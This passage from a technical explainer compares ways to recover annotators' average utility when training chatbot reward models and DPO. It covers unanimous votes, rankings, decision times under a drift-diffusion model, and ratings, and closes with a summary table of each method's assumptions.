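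In the earlier example where 70 percent of users gain 1 unit and 30 percent lose 4, the average lead is −0.5 and the true variance, V, is 5.25. The first term alone predicts a win rate of 38 percent. Adding the variance term raises the prediction to 53 percent, close to the true 52. But the formula for estimating V works best when users differ only slightly. Here it gives 1.9, which raises the predicted win rate only to 43 percent, so the correction would be incomplete. In a simulation with three types of user, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise response, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average utility.

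With a vote from every type on every pair, exact recovery becomes possible. If each type follows a Bradley-Terry model, then

odds that all choose A rather than all choose B = exp(sum of the types' utility differences).

A developer can therefore keep only the unanimous votes and fit the average to them, but this wastes a lot of data. Suppose a panel has ten users from the same example, of whom seven gain 1 unit and three lose 4. Unanimous votes favour the default response by e⁵, or 148 to 1, which correctly reflects the average, but only about one panel in 10,000 would be unanimous.

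Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of annotator, any loss that trains the chatbot directly on the votes must discard the split votes to reliably find the best policy. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type and average their scores, which uses all the data but needs more computing and storage.

An experiment tested the unanimous-vote method on Llama 3 with three simulated annotator types, one preferring long text, one short and one medium-length. The reward model's agreement with average utility rose from 89.6 to 93.9 percent, and DPO's rose from 67.4 to 71.7 percent. The three votes on each training pair were redrawn until they all matched, so the comparison doesn't account for the discarded votes.

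These methods require developers to link answers to people or types. Rankings of three or more responses can help identify the types when nobody has recorded them. Suppose half of one population ranks three responses A-B-C and the other half ranks them C-B-A. In a second population, all six rankings are equally common. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, but a third of the second population puts B first, while nobody in the first does.

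*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports a proof that pairwise choices can't identify the mixture of annotator types and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes a similar argument by Chidambaram and others about DPO. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) shows that if utilities are jointly normal across the population, annotators' choices of the best of three responses determine the averages, spreads and correlations, apart from the overall scale. Pairwise choices don't determine them. In that model, the majority in each pair already prefers the response with the higher average utility, so the third response mainly adds information about the relative sizes of the gaps between averages.

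A ranking alone doesn't measure how strong a preference is. A student who ranks the grant information first may prefer it to everything else on the list by a little or a lot. To recover average utility, a developer who has identified the types must still estimate each type's utilities, for instance from how consistently its members choose.

### Timing the decision

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this to estimate average utility from anonymous annotators who each make only one choice.

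They rely on the drift-diffusion model, a standard model of decisions in psychology. A person's evidence starts at zero and wanders randomly, with a steady drift v equal to the difference in utility between the two responses. The person chooses A when the evidence reaches a threshold b and B when it reaches −b. The probability of choosing A is 1/(1 + exp(−2bv)), so anyone who ignores the times sees ordinary Bradley-Terry choices. The average decision time is

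(b/v) × tanh(bv),

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which levels off at 1 for large values.

With b = 0.5, the choices match those in the earlier example. Someone who gains 1 unit from the new response takes 0.23 time units to choose on average, and someone who loses 4 takes 0.12. If the loss were 100, that person's choices would hardly change, but their average time would fall to 0.005. Decision times can therefore help distinguish a strong preference from a much stronger one when the choices are almost the same.

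The estimator turns each answer into a number, positive if the person chose A and negative if they chose B. Its size depends on the decision time t and is close to b/t − 1/b for fast decisions. Echenique and colleagues prove that their full formula is the only smooth one whose average equals the person's utility difference for every possible drift. Averaging over annotators therefore gives the difference in average utility, whatever the shape of the utility distributions. With many different responses, an ordinary regression on the responses' features gives the differences in average utility.

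The threshold b is usually unknown, but we can estimate it from response times because the frequency of extremely fast answers depends mainly on b and very little on people's preferences. If the model holds, the method eventually finds the response with the highest average utility and eliminates the distortion that Gölz and colleagues prove unavoidable for single choices.

Echenique and colleagues tested the response-time method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one up to a year later. They compared each estimate with the average of 98 separate Bradley-Terry fits, one per person. With samples of up to 5,000 choices, the response-time estimate came within about 4 degrees of that average, while the standard fit levelled off between 6 and 7 degrees. This is a real improvement, but the standard fit was already close, and the problem had only two features,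 the amount of money and the delay.

Judging chatbot responses would be a harder test. An annotator may spend a minute reading before starting to decide, and reading speed has little to do with strength of preference. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjusting for time not spent deciding. They also assume that every annotator has the same threshold, which amounts to a common β. Under that assumption, an annotator who rushes would appear to have stronger preferences than one who thinks carefully. Standard preference datasets don't record response times, though they would be easy to collect.

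### Asking for ratings

When annotators rate responses, they report directly how strongly they like each one. A reward model trained by least squares to predict these ratings converges to each response's mean rating, whatever the distribution of ratings, so this works even when the distributions cross.

Ratings are hard to compare across annotators because people use rating scales differently. Suppose one annotator rates A 5 and B 1, while another rates A 3 and B 4. A's average is 4 and B's is 2.5. But the second annotator may feel just as strongly as the first but avoid the ends of the scale, in which case the first has four times as much influence on the result. Rescaling each annotator's ratings to have the same spread would correct for such habits, but it would also remove real differences in how much people care. Those differences make the Pell Grant information valuable on average.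 The ratings alone don't show whether a difference in spread comes from habit or from how much people care.

Nagpal proposes combining ratings with the Bradley-Terry or Plackett-Luce model. The scores come from comparisons, and the ratings are used to estimate the common survival curve that the proportional-hazards model leaves unspecified. Raising that curve to a different power for each response gives an estimate of its whole utility distribution. Nagpal estimates the curve with a method that Breslow introduced for survival data in 1972. At each rating level, it divides the number of ratings at that level by the sum of the hazard multipliers for all ratings at or above it, then sums the results to get the cumulative hazard.

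This helps only if the hazards are proportional, so it can't fix the problem Nagpal raises. Suppose a developer has 100 ratings of each of the two original jokes and gives the pun a hazard 1.5 times the risky joke's, to match the 60–40 vote. The estimated curves then imply that 39 percent of annotators rate the pun above 3, when none do, and that 53 percent rate the risky joke above 3, when 60 percent do. The estimated curves never cross, whatever ratings the developer collects. Averaging each joke's ratings would be simpler and more accurate.

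Coarser labels take less work to collect. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) adds labels of good, normal or bad to some of the comparisons used to train a distributional reward model. Training pushes each response's probability into the part of the scale that matches its label. The labels changed overall benchmark scores by less than 1 percentage point, and those benchmarks don't measure average utility. A single label could also do harm when a response is polarizing. If the label is "normal", training moves probability towards the middle of the scale, where few annotators' ratings may lie.

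### Comparing the remedies

The table lists what each method would need and what it could recover if its assumptions held.

| Method | Extra data | Main assumption | What it recovers | Tested on real people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign estimator | None | Jointly symmetric utilities | Order of average utilities | No, only simulated people for average utility |
| Repeated comparisons | Several answers by one person to the same question | Independent errors and a common β | Differences in average utility | No, simulated answers only |
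| Two comparisons per person | Links between answers by the same person | Bradley-Terry choices and modest disagreement | A partial correction to DPO | No |
| Votes from every type | Annotators' types, and a vote from each on every pair | Bradley-Terry choices within each type | Differences in average utility | No |
| Rankings of three or more | Longer rankings or best-of-three choices | A model of types, or jointly normal utilities | Types, or averages and correlations up to scale | No, theory only |
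| Response times | Time taken for each choice | Drift-diffusion model with a common threshold | Differences in average utility, up to scale | Yes, on choices about money |
| Averaged ratings | Ratings of each response | Everyone uses the scale alike | Average utility on the rating scale | Yes, but only for predicting choices |
| Ratings with a common curve | Some ratings | Proportional hazards | Whole utility distributions | No |
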